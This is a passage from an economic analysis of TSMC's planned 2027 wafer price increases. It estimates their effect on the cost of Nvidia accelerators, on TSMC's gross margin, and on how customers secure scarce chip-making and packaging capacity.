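The $900 for the processor chips is close to the $885 above because both use the same inputs. Epoch AI's total is also fairly close to an estimate of about $6,000 by an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, reported by Tom's Hardware. Packaging losses are the least certain item and could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700.

An extra $114 is 1.8% of the production cost but only 0.3% to 0.4% of the selling price. The selling price is a rough figure from a remark Jensen Huang made in 2024. He later said the price would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip.

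The 20% increase in packaging prices that TSMC was reportedly considering would add $220 to the cost of a B200, about twice as much as the wafer price rise would add.

Memory has a bigger effect than either. The memory in a B200 costs more than three times as much as its processor chips, so a 3% rise in memory prices adds as much to the cost as a 10% rise in wafer prices. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $3,700 more to make, including the memory lost in packaging. The fourfold rise in DRAM prices was for conventional memory and doesn't apply directly to high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia's servers also contain plenty of conventional memory.

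The B200's cost breakdown isn't unusual. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The share spent on processor chips stayed at 13% to 14%. In 2025 the four companies' chips used about $7 billion of processor wafers and $31.5 billion of memory. A 10% price rise on each would have added about $0.7 billion for the wafers and more than $3 billion for the memory.

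Nvidia has reportedly been changing its products to use less memory. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, describes a plan to build Rubin Ultra, a future accelerator, with memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) cites the brokerage GF Securities, which calculated that cutting the memory in a Vera Rubin rack could reduce the related costs by nearly 50%. (That presumably means the cost of the memory, since it is hard to see how it could halve the cost of the whole rack.)

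But even memory is a fairly small part of what the final buyer pays. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) estimates that the high-bandwidth memory in one Rubin Ultra rack costs $1.5 million, or about 7% of the total. For a B200, memory is 7% to 10% of the selling price.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 is about 80%, so a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for about $32,000. If Nvidia cut its margin to 79%, the price would fall by about $1,500, to about $30,500. That saving is 13 times what the rise in wafer prices adds to the chip's cost.

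The margin can also magnify a cost increase. If its costs rose by $114, Nvidia would have to charge $570 more to keep its margin at 80%. That is still less than 2% of the price.

Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the companies that build Nvidia-based servers have told some of the biggest customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases. The higher prices apply to systems shipped from early 2027, when TSMC's increase is also due to take effect, but the higher wafer price would account for less than two of those 15 percentage points. Bloomberg's sources said the size of the increase depends on the generation of chip and on how much memory the system has.

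### What the surcharge does to the average

The 12% to 13% increase given earlier for a customer that buys 20% more wafers than it committed to is a weighted average. If the customer committed to 100 wafers and buys 120, the price of the first 100 rises by 10% and the price of the other 20 by 25%, so the average rise is:

(100 × 10% + 20 × 25%) ÷ 120 = 12.5%

A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the surcharge by the share of wafers beyond the commitment and add the base increase. Here a sixth of the wafers carry the 15% surcharge, which adds 2.5 percentage points. If the customer had bought 200 wafers, half would carry the surcharge and the average rise would be 17.5%.

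The reports leave unclear whether the base increase and the surcharge add, as assumed here, or compound. TrendForce describes the surcharge as coming "on top of the base adjustment", which could mean either. Compounding would raise the average in the example to only 12.75%, a difference small enough to ignore in most budgets. The forecast of how many wafers the customer will need matters much more.

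The surcharge is trivial compared with what the accelerators from a wafer sell for. A 15% surcharge on a $17,000 wafer is $2,550, while the wafer makes about 15 saleable B200s, which sell for at least $450,000 in total.

### Who can pass the cost on

Nvidia can easily pass on TSMC's increase, because demand for its chips exceeds supply and its customers have few alternatives. It could also afford to absorb it. Estimates of Nvidia's spending at TSMC in 2026 range from $33 billion to about $39 billion, so a 10% rise on all of those purchases would cost it up to about $3.9 billion a year. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October alone, with a gross margin of 74.8%. Absorbing the whole increase would lower that margin by less than one percentage point.

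The rise in memory costs better shows how Nvidia responds to an increase large enough to matter. In August, Nvidia expected its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January, then recover to 72–73% in financial year 2028 as its own price rises took effect, according to TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the recovery was delayed because Nvidia was buying scarce memory well ahead of the Rubin launch, several quarters before customers started paying more. By November, Nvidia had revised its pricing strategy for financial year 2028 because of rising costs, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

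Even with a lower margin, Nvidia is probably passing all of its extra costs on to customers. Suppose a system used to sell for $100 and cost $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If the price rises by 15% and the margin falls to 72.5%, the system now costs about $32 to make and earns Nvidia a gross profit of about $83, up from $75. Customers would be paying for all of the extra cost and more. Nvidia's real figures will differ, since not every product is going up by 15%, but its margin can fall even if it passes on the full increase in costs.

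Cloud companies that design their own chips avoid Nvidia's margin but still pay TSMC's increase through their partners. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon uses firms such as Marvell and Alchip for its Trainium chips. These partners may add their own margin to any increase, as Nvidia could.

These companies pay less for each chip, so the same dollar increase is a larger share of their cost. Epoch AI's estimates of Google's payments to Broadcom and of TPU shipments in early 2026 imply a cost of very roughly $12,000 per TPU. Assuming a TPU contains about as much silicon as a B200, a 10% wafer price rise would add around 1% to that cost.

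Google and Amazon use most of these chips to run their own services and to rent out computing. They can recover the cost through rental prices, where it will be hard to notice among the costs of electricity, buildings and networking. Even with their own chips, they also rely on the memory makers. Fortune points out that the amount of memory they can get will partly determine how far they can reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

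Apple's case is different because its chips are small and it sells them inside phones. Most of MyDrivers' $10 to $20 per processor probably comes from the move to 2nm rather than the price rise. If a chip measures 100 square millimetres and the yield is 80%, a wafer holds about 512 working chips. At the rumoured price of $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, each working chip costs about $59, and a price rise of 5% to 10% adds $3 to $6. Moving the same chip from 3nm to 2nm would add about $20 by itself, or less if the new node lets Apple make the chip smaller.

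Apple could absorb $6 on a phone that sells for about $1,000, or include it in the next price rise. According to Fortune, both Apple and Qualcomm said recently that chip shortages had forced them to raise prices.

A wafer price rise hurts small designers much more. In November, foundries sent notices of increases of 10% to more than 20%. TechSpot reported that Taiwanese chip designers would lose 4 to 5 percentage points of gross margin if they couldn't pass the increases on. That implies wafers cost them between 20% and 50% of their revenue, compared with 3% to 4% for a B200. A designer with a gross margin of 30% would lose about 15% of its gross profit.

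These companies expect the higher costs to affect products they ship from March or April 2027, and they are trying to agree new prices with their customers before then. They will find it hardest to raise prices on their cheapest chips. Some have said that if customers refuse to share the cost, they would drop products or leave markets and use their wafers for more valuable chips. For a manufacturer that relies on a cheap chip from one of these designers, losing the chip may therefore be a bigger risk than paying 10% more for it. The manufacturer should probably ask now whether the supplier plans to keep making it.

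### Where the estimate could go wrong

Yield is the easiest input to get wrong, because companies keep it secret and it changes over time, usually improving as a foundry gains experience with a chip. If the yield of the B200's processor chips rose from 60% to 66%, that would cancel out a 10% increase in the wafer price. Early in a new accelerator's life, yield could easily be low enough to make the added cost per chip 50% higher than the central estimate.

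Changes in discounts can make a customer's real price increase larger or smaller than the reported one. A customer that loses a 5% discount when prices rise by 10% pays almost 16% more. TSMC did something similar in 2021, when it stopped giving discounts to its biggest customers.

The starting price is uncertain too. Epoch AI checked its assumption of $20,000 for a 3nm wafer by using it to estimate how many wafers TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025. Its totals were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm, possibly because the average customer was paying more than $20,000. But an error of that size would change the estimated increase in an accelerator's cost by only about $10.

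A change of node causes the largest mistakes in these estimates. A wafer costs $17,000 for Blackwell and $19,500 for Rubin, a 15% increase before TSMC raises any price. With a 10% price rise, the Rubin wafer would cost 26% more than the Blackwell wafer. A buyer comparing the two might conclude that TSMC had raised its prices by a quarter, when most of the difference pays for a newer process.

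## Estimating what restraint costs TSMC in margin

Each 10% price increase that TSMC forgoes costs it about three points of gross margin and, at 2026 volumes, up to $17.6 billion a year in revenue. Nobody outside the company knows how much more it could have charged, but the shortage of its newest wafers suggests that it gave up tens of billions of dollars a year. The 2027 increases will recover some of that money, but they may help the margin much less because TSMC's costs are rising too.

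### What moved the margin

| Quarter | Gross margin | What TSMC said raised it | What TSMC said lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | Cost savings, fuller factories | Exchange rate, overseas factories |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | Cost savings, exchange rate, fuller factories | |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | Cost savings, fuller factories, exchange rate | |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% | Cost savings, fuller factories | Overseas factories |
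| Q3 2026 | 66.4% | | Start-up of 2nm production |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% | Cost savings | 2nm, overseas factories |

The 2025 rows come from two TSMC transcripts, *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) and *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 2026 rows come from the transcripts by LSEG and 张. If the forecast is right, TSMC's margin for all of 2026 will be about 66.5%, up from 59.9% in 2025.

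TSMC (2022) names six factors that determine its profitability: the development and ramp-up of leading technology, pricing, cost, capacity utilisation, technology mix and the exchange rate. TSMC didn't give pricing as a main reason for the change in any of these quarters.

Utilisation, the share of a factory's capacity in use, affects TSMC's margin because many of its costs are fixed. According to TSMC's annual report for 2020, these costs don't fall when demand does, and higher output spreads them over more wafers. One such cost is depreciation, the gradual write-off of equipment. In January 2026 TSMC expected it to rise by a high-teens percentage that year, while revenue is now on course to rise by about 44%.

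The cost savings include getting more wafers out of the same machines. Wei told analysts in January that a productivity gain of 1% or 2% from using AI in the factories was "free to TSMC". If a factory makes 2% more wafers at no extra cost, a 66% margin rises by about 0.7 points.

The exchange rate has had a large effect on TSMC's margin. TSMC earns mostly US dollars and has many of its costs in New Taiwan dollars, so its margin rises when the Taiwanese currency weakens. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in October 2025 that each 1% move changes the margin by about 0.4 percentage points. The US dollar rose 3.7%, from NT$29.91 in the third quarter of 2025 to NT$31.01 in the fourth, which would explain about 1.5 points of the fourth quarter's 2.8-point margin improvement. By the third quarter of 2026, the rate was close to NT$32.

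TSMC's margin was 6.9 points higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Currency probably added 2.5 to 3 points, and the start of 2nm production took away 3 to 4, if TSMC's July forecast was right. The overseas factories lowered the margin by about 2 points in both periods, so they contributed little to the change. Fuller factories, higher productivity, the maturing 3nm process, and any price increases beyond what was needed to offset inflation must therefore have added roughly 7 or 8 points in total.

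Huang says price increases have contributed almost nothing to TSMC's margin. On the January call, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% for the second year running and asked whether this was the new normal. Huang replied that the average would keep rising because each new node costs more, but that in the last few years the benefit from pricing had been "just enough to cover the inflation cost" of tools, materials and labour.

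Huang's account is plausible, although TSMC publishes nothing that would confirm it and he has good reason to play down price increases when customers are listening. If the reported January 2026 increase of 3% to 10% applied to every 5nm and 3nm wafer, it would have added 0.5 to 2 percentage points to the first-quarter margin before inflation. The margin rose by 3.9 points that quarter, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

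### What a price rise would add

At a gross margin of g, $100 of sales costs TSMC $100 × (1 − g) to produce. If it raises prices by p and sells the same wafers at the same cost, its revenue grows to $100 × (1 + p) and its costs stay where they were. So:

new margin = 1 − (1 − g) ÷ (1 + p)

The table starts from a margin of 66%, the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast. The last column applies each increase to TSMC's expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion.

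| Price rise | New gross margin | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.6% | $9 billion |
| 10% | 69.1% | $18 billion |
| 20% | 71.7% | $35 billion |
| 50% | 77.3% | $88 billion |
| 70% | 80.0% | $123 billion |
| 300% (a fourfold price) | 91.5% | $528 billion |

Each further price increase adds less to the margin, because costs become a smaller share of the price. The extra revenue doesn't shrink in the same way, and all of it is profit before tax if costs stay the same. TSMC expects to pay tax at 17% to 18% in 2026, so a 10% increase would be worth about $14.5 billion to shareholders.

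Wei joked in July that he would be happy with a margin of 68%. Raising the margin from 66% to 68% would take a price increase of just over 6%, which is within the range that Nikkei reported for 2027.

Huang's rule about the exchange rate is the same formula. When the New Taiwan dollar weakens by 1%, TSMC receives 1% more in its own currency for each wafer. At the 59.5% margin TSMC had when Huang spoke, the formula gives the same 0.4-point increase that he did. The currency's 7% fall over the following year therefore raised TSMC's margin about as much as a 7% price rise would have, without costing customers anything.

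### How much revenue TSMC gave up

The cost of restraint depends on what TSMC would otherwise have charged. If the alternative is the 80% margin that Wei called a target in June, the cost is $123 billion a year, slightly more than TSMC's gross profit for 2026. That figure is an upper limit and is probably far above the real cost.

The formula's main problem is that it assumes TSMC would sell just as many wafers at higher prices. During a shortage this is reasonable for small increases on the scarcest nodes, since another customer would take any wafer that one gave up. But TSMC's mature nodes were mostly not scarce and demand for phones was weak, so a 70% increase on everything would have lost orders immediately. If TSMC sold 20% fewer wafers and none of its costs fell, the extra revenue would drop from $123 billion to $63 billion and the margin would reach 75% instead of 80%.

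A calculation based on one year's revenue leaves out the damage that would come years later if higher prices drove customers to rivals.

TSMC also couldn't have collected the extra money straight away, because by July it had already agreed on many of its 2026 and 2027 prices. To charge 70% more in 2027, it would have had to reopen those agreements.

A better benchmark is the price at which demand for the newest wafers would have matched supply. Investors' assumption that demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply gives a starting point. Those nodes brought in 41% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, or roughly $67 billion a year. The price that would have ended the shortage depends on how strongly customers respond to price:

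| If a 1% price rise cuts demand by about | Price rise needed | Revenue forgone a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14–22% | $9–15 billion |
| 1% | 30–50% | $20–33 billion |
| 0.5% | 69–125% | $46–84 billion |

Nobody has measured how demand responds to price, and the gap may have been larger than investors assumed. Demand for AI accelerators probably responds even less than in the last row, because wafers make up only 3% to 4% of a B200's selling price. Nvidia would be unlikely to cancel an order over a 20% increase in wafer prices. Phone makers, which use the same 3nm lines, are more sensitive to price.

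The middle row, which puts the cost of restraint at 17% to 28% of TSMC's 2026 gross profit, is a reasonable guess if TSMC charges all its customers similar prices. A 5% to 10% increase on these nodes in 2027 would recover $3 billion to $7 billion of that cost, and the surcharge on extra orders would recover some more. The cost would be much higher if TSMC could charge AI customers far more than phone makers without damaging its relationships.

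### How much of the 2027 increase covers higher costs

TSMC expects two things to keep pulling its margin down: new process nodes and factories abroad.

In January TSMC expected the start-up of 2nm production to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its margin for the whole of 2026. In July it forecast a reduction of 3 to 4 points for the second half. The second half should bring in about 57% of the year's revenue, so that reduction equals about 2 points over the full year, which is no worse than the January forecast.

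These figures imply that TSMC was making very little on 2nm wafers. The wafers brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, or about 7% of all revenue. To lower the company's overall gross margin by 3 to 4 points, they must have had a gross margin of between 13% and 27%. At the rumoured price of $30,000, each wafer would have cost TSMC between $22,000 and $26,000 to make.

This should improve. According to LSEG, TSMC expected 3nm, which entered volume production in late 2022, to reach the company's average margin in the second half of 2026. Huang had said earlier that 2nm was structurally more profitable than 3nm. But A14 is due in 2028 and will start the cycle again. The equipment for a given monthly output costs substantially more at 2nm than at 3nm, and TSMC expects A14 to cost more still.

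The overseas factories affect TSMC's margin more gradually. TSMC has long forecast that they would take 2 to 3 points off its margin in their early years and 3 to 4 points later. So far, that forecast has been too pessimistic. TSMC cut its estimate for 2025 to between 1 and 2 points, and in October 2026 it said the figure for 2026 would be close to 2, crediting its larger overall scale and cost savings. It still expects to lose 3 to 4 points over the next few years, as more American factories start up.

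Most of that will come from Arizona. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would pay for probably four or more factories, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. TSMC plans to eventually put about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and newer nodes in Arizona.

TSMC doesn't publish what an Arizona wafer costs to make. Wei said in January that the defect rate there was almost as low as in Taiwan, so wasted wafers are unlikely to be the main reason for the higher cost. He expects the cost to fall as TSMC builds a large cluster of factories on the site.

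Gross margin understates how much charging more for American wafers helps TSMC. Suppose a Taiwanese wafer sells for $100 and costs $34 to make. If the Arizona version costs 50% more to make and sells for 15% more, TSMC gets $115 for a wafer that costs $51. Its gross profit per wafer falls only from $66 to $64, but its gross margin falls from 66% to 56%.

The formula also works in reverse. If higher costs take d points off the margin, the price rise that restores it is:

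p = d ÷ (1 − g)

With a 66% margin, TSMC would need to raise prices by 8.8% to offset a 3-point drag and by 11.8% to offset a 4-point drag. An increase of 5% to 10% would therefore at best roughly protect its margin if it faced a new drag of that size in 2027.

However, the 66% margin already reflects the 2nm start-up and a reduction of about 2 points from the overseas factories. If that reduction grew to 3 or 4 points, margin would fall by only another 1 or 2 points, which a price rise of 3% to 6% would cover. The effect of 2nm is harder to predict. TSMC expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027, so low-margin wafers will make up more of its sales, but each one should become cheaper to make. TSMC also faces inflation. In April it warned that conflict in the Middle East was likely to raise the price of some chemicals and gases, and by July it was paying more for machines.

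An extra cost of 3 to 4 points is $3 to $4 on every $100 of sales. TSMC could recover all of that money by raising prices 3% to 4%. But keeping its margin at 66% would take a rise of 9% to 12%, because TSMC would have to charge customers $2.94 more for every extra dollar it spends.

A customer who accepts that TSMC should pass on its costs may reasonably object to paying almost three times those costs. A slightly lower gross margin would not have hurt TSMC's shareholders much either. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports record earnings for a quarter in which the gross margin fell.

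TSMC has an argument for keeping its gross margin percentage up. Newer factories need more capital per wafer, and investors expect a return on that capital. Gross margin doesn't account for that return. But this is an argument for higher profits, and TSMC shouldn't present it as simply passing on costs.

### Whether TSMC is taking a larger share

TSMC seems to want more of the money its customers make. In January it raised its long-term gross margin target from at least 53% to at least 56%. In October Wei said that semiconductors would become more valuable within the global supply chain, giving customers and TSMC more opportunities to capture that value.

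Simpson's estimate of average prices supports the same conclusion. If TSMC's average wafer sold for $100 in 2024 and $120 in 2025, its reported margins imply that the cost of making it rose from about $44 to $48, so TSMC kept roughly $16 of the extra $20. This calculation ignores packaging revenue and currency changes. Much of the price increase came from a shift to newer nodes, so customers did get more advanced chips for the extra money.

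TSMC's 66% margin is also far above its target. It could cut every price by 23% and still earn a 56% margin. But the target is an average "through the cycle", which includes years when the factories are partly empty. If TSMC sold 20% fewer wafers and none of its costs fell, its margin would drop to 57.5% without any price cut. TSMC is spending more than $60 billion a year on factories, so it has some reason to want the extra margin.

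TSMC gets a small share of the gross profit on Nvidia's chips, and a 10% price increase would barely change it. TSMC receives roughly $2,200 for the processor chips and packaging in each working B200. At its average margin, its gross profit is about $1,450, compared with about $25,600 for Nvidia, so it gets 5.4% of their combined gross profit. If TSMC raised wafer prices by 10% and Nvidia absorbed the whole increase, TSMC's share would rise to 5.8%.

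At that rate, TSMC would need many rounds of increases to take a large part of Nvidia's profit. Small chip designers are much more vulnerable, because a similar increase could take several percentage points off their margins. The claim that TSMC is taking a larger share of its customers' profit is therefore most convincing for these small designers, which have the least profit.

TSMC's gross margin for 2027 should give a better answer. Suppose wafer prices rise by an average of 7.5%, adding about 6.5% to total revenue, and the overseas factories take another 1 or 2 percentage points off the margin. The margin would then be 65% to 66% with 3% inflation in TSMC's other costs, or 66% to 67% with no inflation. A result between 65% and 67% would mean that the price increases had mostly protected the margin. A result of 70% would mean that either TSMC had become much more productive or customers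 had paid more than the reports suggested.

This comparison requires adjusting for the exchange rate first, because a 5% rise in the US dollar against the New Taiwan dollar would add about 1.6 points to TSMC's margin even if the company raised no prices.

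## Getting capacity when price does not decide who is served

TSMC allocates its scarce capacity mainly by judging how much each customer will really use, so offering more money doesn't automatically get a customer more wafers. In late 2026, TSMC was reportedly also judging whether customers could pay. This suits large, established buyers. For a company selling AI accelerators, paying a 15% surcharge is far cheaper than waiting six months, provided TSMC has the wafers to sell.

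### How TSMC shares out wafers

TSMC starts with forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies that buy those customers' chips. It then discounts the total because, as Wei said on the July call, "all the truth together is not a truth" (LSEG transcript). Even honest forecasts can add up to more than real demand. If three chip designers each expect to win the same data-centre contract, the total counts it three times.

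Customers also have a reason to overstate their needs during a shortage. On the cost estimates given earlier, a wafer of B200 chips costs about $17,000 and brings Nvidia roughly $354,000 in gross profit. If Nvidia couldn't get more wafers later, reserving an extra one would be profitable on average even if Nvidia had only a 5% chance of needing it and had to pay for it either way.

So TSMC estimates demand itself by comparing customers' requests with its view of the whole market and with the progress of data centres. In July Wei said its checks include the buildings, their locations and the racks of servers. By October it was also weighing cloud companies' capital spending, finances and power supply, according to 박's (2026) report on the results call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply after these checks, and that supply would be even tighter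 in 2027.

TSMC doesn't publish how much it cuts from a customer's forecast, and Wei admitted that its judgement "might not be correct". A customer that can show a signed contract and a data centre with a power connection presumably has a better case than one with only a sales forecast.

TSMC also tries to balance capacity among different types of processor, since an accelerator is little use without a general-purpose processor (CPU) to run alongside it. Both kinds of chip use the same leading-edge nodes. Demand for CPUs has risen with agentic AI, which refers to systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

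Moving machines between nodes also changes which customers TSMC can serve. The shares of wafer revenue that TSMC reported imply that 3nm sales grew by more than 25% between the second and third quarters, while 5nm sales fell slightly. Converting 5nm machines to 3nm would have this effect, though changes in demand could too. According to 张, TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, so building new 3nm fabs departs from its usual practice.

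Personal contact still matters a lot. The Liberty Times, relaying a CNBC report, describes senior vice president Kevin Zhang as one of the key people who decide which chip companies get capacity. The head of TSMC's North American business said he took at least ten calls a day about wafers. Sid Sheth, chief executive of the AI chip start-up d-Matrix, has worked with TSMC for more than 20 years, and his head of manufacturing has been visiting it since 1992. A start-up without people who have such long ties to TSMC probably finds it harder to get the company's attention.

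Some buyers can't get capacity at any price. New US export rules took effect on 19 November, and *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites sources who say TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer has a US licence. Most Chinese designers will have to use 28nm or 40nm instead, without advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory.

### Credit limits and prepayment

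On 16 November Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that TSMC was setting a credit limit for each customer. According to 东方财富网, which relayed the story, TSMC starts from the customer's balance sheet and also considers past losses, how competitive the customer's products are and its business outlook. A customer that orders more than its limit must pay the difference in cash. Some must also pay in advance to hold their capacity.

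The story relied on unnamed industry sources. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TSMC has neither confirmed it nor announced a new policy. Later versions list almost the same criteria, so they add little support. TechSpot, for example, credits a Chinese technology site that also cites industry sources.

TSMC's October remarks about finances are the best confirmation available, but they were about the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. They don't show that TSMC limits credit to its direct customers or asks them for cash.

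TSMC's accounts do suggest a motive, because it had more to lose if a large customer failed. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) show that customers owed it NT$435.8 billion at the end of June, 56% more than six months earlier, while quarterly revenue in dollars had grown by only about a fifth. Customers weren't obviously paying late, since TSMC was collecting its money in 29 days on average.

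东方财富网 puts prepayments at NT$234.2 billion ($7.4 billion) at the end of June, a little over half of what customers owed TSMC. That was before the reported tightening, so the figure isn't evidence that TSMC had changed its terms. Part of the policy may also be routine, because accounting standards already require companies to estimate losses from customers who don't pay.

If the reports are right, the limit restricts how much a customer can buy on credit, not how much it can buy in total. This matters most to companies that are short of cash. Firms that help cloud companies design custom chips are especially exposed because they pay TSMC when the wafers leave the fab but are paid themselves only after packaging and delivery. MediaTek, GUC and Alchip, three Taiwanese companies in this business, have reportedly been raising money through bonds, share sales and bank loans.

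When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC would finance its customers or their customers, as some chip designers do, Wei said it had no such arrangements.

### Paying the surcharge or waiting six months

Suppose Nvidia needs 1,000 wafers beyond its commitment, enough for about 15,000 B200s. At $17,000 a wafer, a 15% surcharge costs $2.55 million. The chips sell for $450 million at $30,000 each, including about $354 million in gross profit. The table compares the surcharge with a six-month wait, assuming that $105 in six months is worth the same to Nvidia as $100 now.

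| What happens | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| It pays the surcharge and gets the wafers now | $2.6 million |
| It waits, and every buyer waits too | $17 million |
| It waits, and the chip's price falls 5% | $38 million |
| It waits, and a tenth of buyers go elsewhere | $51 million |
| It waits, and every buyer goes elsewhere | $354 million |

In the last case, Nvidia loses all $450 million in revenue but saves the cost of making the chips. Even in the mildest case, waiting costs more than six times as much as the surcharge. The surcharge would have to reach about 100% before waiting became cheaper.

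A company selling a chip with a thin margin has more reason to wait. If wafers cost it 40% of its revenue and its gross margin is 30%, a 15% surcharge takes $6 from every $100 of sales, while a six-month delay costs only about $1.40 if its buyers wait. The company is better off waiting unless it expects the delay to lose it more than about a sixth of its sales.

The comparison also assumes that the surcharge buys prompt delivery. Nikkei described it as a price for extra volume, which doesn't guarantee that TSMC will have any. Before agreeing to pay, a buyer should ask for a delivery date and make sure it has packaging capacity for the extra wafers.

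### Reserving, prepaying or redesigning

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to volume early | Base price and a place in TSMC's plans | The buyer may have to pay for wafers it doesn't need |
| Pay the surcharge | No need to commit | TSMC may have no extra wafers |
| Prepay | May secure capacity for a buyer with weak credit | Ties up cash |
| Design for a less crowded node | Avoids the worst shortage | Slower or less efficient chip, and years of design work |
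| Package elsewhere | Avoids TSMC's packaging queue | Still needs TSMC's wafers |
| Move to Samsung or Intel | A second source of wafers | Slow and expensive |

How many wafers a customer should commit to buying depends on whether it can get more later. If TSMC could always supply extra wafers at a 15% surcharge, a customer should reserve only those it was at least 87% sure of needing, assuming it had to pay in full for any it didn't use. If extra wafers might not be available, an accelerator maker should reserve far more. Customers therefore have good reason to find out how TSMC treats unused commitments before considering the surcharge.

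Prepaying is a hidden price increase, and it is larger for companies that borrow at high rates. Paying for a $17,000 wafer a year early costs $850 in interest at 5%. At 15% it costs $2,550, the same as the surcharge.

Moving an accelerator back one generation may not avoid the shortage, because TSMC shares capacity among 7nm, 5nm and 3nm. Mature nodes have more spare capacity, except on the lines that make power-management chips and sensors, but they are too inefficient for the main processor. A designer can still split a product into several chips and put only the most demanding parts on 3nm.

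Moving to the next process generation may not help either. TSMC expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027, but many customers are waiting for it. According to 张, by October more customers were working on A14 than had been on 2nm at the same stage, so a company that wants A14 wafers in 2028 should already be talking to TSMC.

### Packaging at Intel

Outside packaging is the only alternative Wei openly encouraged. Intel's EMIB-T connects neighbouring chips through small pieces of silicon set into the base of the package, while the original form of CoWoS puts one large piece of silicon under all of them. Wei said in July that the technology looked good "according to the newspaper", so his comment was at most a weak technical endorsement.

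He also dismissed the idea that Intel could use packaging to win wafer orders, pointing out that ASE, a large packaging company, had never become a rival in wafers. The comparison is weak because Intel runs a leading-edge foundry and ASE doesn't. A customer that packages its chips at Intel will at least get to know a possible second supplier.

The main risk of using a new packaging supplier is that more packages fail. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 79% of B200s work after packaging. If only 70% worked at a new supplier, lost chips and memory would add about $600 to the cost of each good accelerator. That is small compared with the gross profit of more than $23,000 on each one, if the alternative is to leave finished wafers in storage.

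An analyst asked in October whether TSMC would take over the work if a rival failed to deliver. Wei said only that getting customers' products to market was his first priority. TSMC's own packaging lines are full, so customers shouldn't count on TSMC to step in. They should also check who will test the finished modules, because Wei said in July that testing machines were also in short supply.

### Moving a design to Samsung or Intel

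Wei estimates that adopting a foundry's technology takes about five years, but he has an interest in making a switch sound difficult. Much of that time goes to preparing capacity, since TSMC needs three to five years to build a fab and bring it to full output. A customer whose new foundry already has spare capacity can skip most of this preparation. The rest of the process probably takes two to three years, judging by how far ahead TSMC's customers now start.

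A customer that already knows TSMC's processes, as Qualcomm did, can move to TSMC faster. Qualcomm launched the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor that Samsung made, in December 2021, and a version made by TSMC in May 2022. It must have started the second design well before the first went on sale, but the move almost certainly took much less than five years.

Five years is therefore a plausible estimate for a newcomer whose foundry must build capacity, but too high for an experienced customer moving to a fab with spare capacity. Neither could start from scratch in late 2026 and have chips in volume in 2027.

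Some companies have started to explore other suppliers. In June DIGITIMES reported market talk that Google might move TPU work to Intel and that Samsung might make some AMD products, though it described the rumoured moves in its headline as minor for TSMC. In October Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told CNBC that the major chipmakers had begun testing at Intel, partly because customers wanted a second supplier to keep TSMC's prices reasonable. Much work remains between testing and moving a product, but testing shortens any later move, so it is worth paying for even if the customer hopes to stay with TSMC.

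### Terafab

TSMC may itself end up using someone else's factory. *TSMC chair says CoPoS could scale within years* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wei played down the threat from Musk's Terafab on 4 June. By October TSMC was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, and Wei was open to various forms of cooperation as long as TSMC ran the fab.

TSMC could gain a good deal from this, because a partner could take on some of the investment. It told shareholders in June that the AI boom had left it with most of that burden. Musk's companies would get an experienced operator, but they would probably be less independent of TSMC than they would have been with their own factory.

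Other customers can't count on Terafab for capacity. The two sides hadn't agreed on anything by the October call, and Wei didn't say who would own the plant or get its wafers. If Terafab takes as long as TSMC's own fabs, it will reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

### Who gains from rationing

TSMC's ten largest customers provided 78% of its revenue in 2025, an average of about $9.5 billion each, compared with about $51 million for each of the other 524. The largest customers benefit most when wafers cost less than buyers would pay. They keep much of the $20 billion to $33 billion a year that TSMC may be giving up, and little of it reaches buyers of AI chips.

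| Buyer | Under rationing | If TSMC raised prices until the shortage ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and other large customers | Cheaper wafers, but not as many as they want | As many wafers as they will pay for, at a lower profit on each |
| Well-funded start-up with a valuable chip | May wait behind older customers | Could outbid them |
| Poorly funded start-up | May need cash in advance and still have to wait | Needs even more cash, but knows the price |
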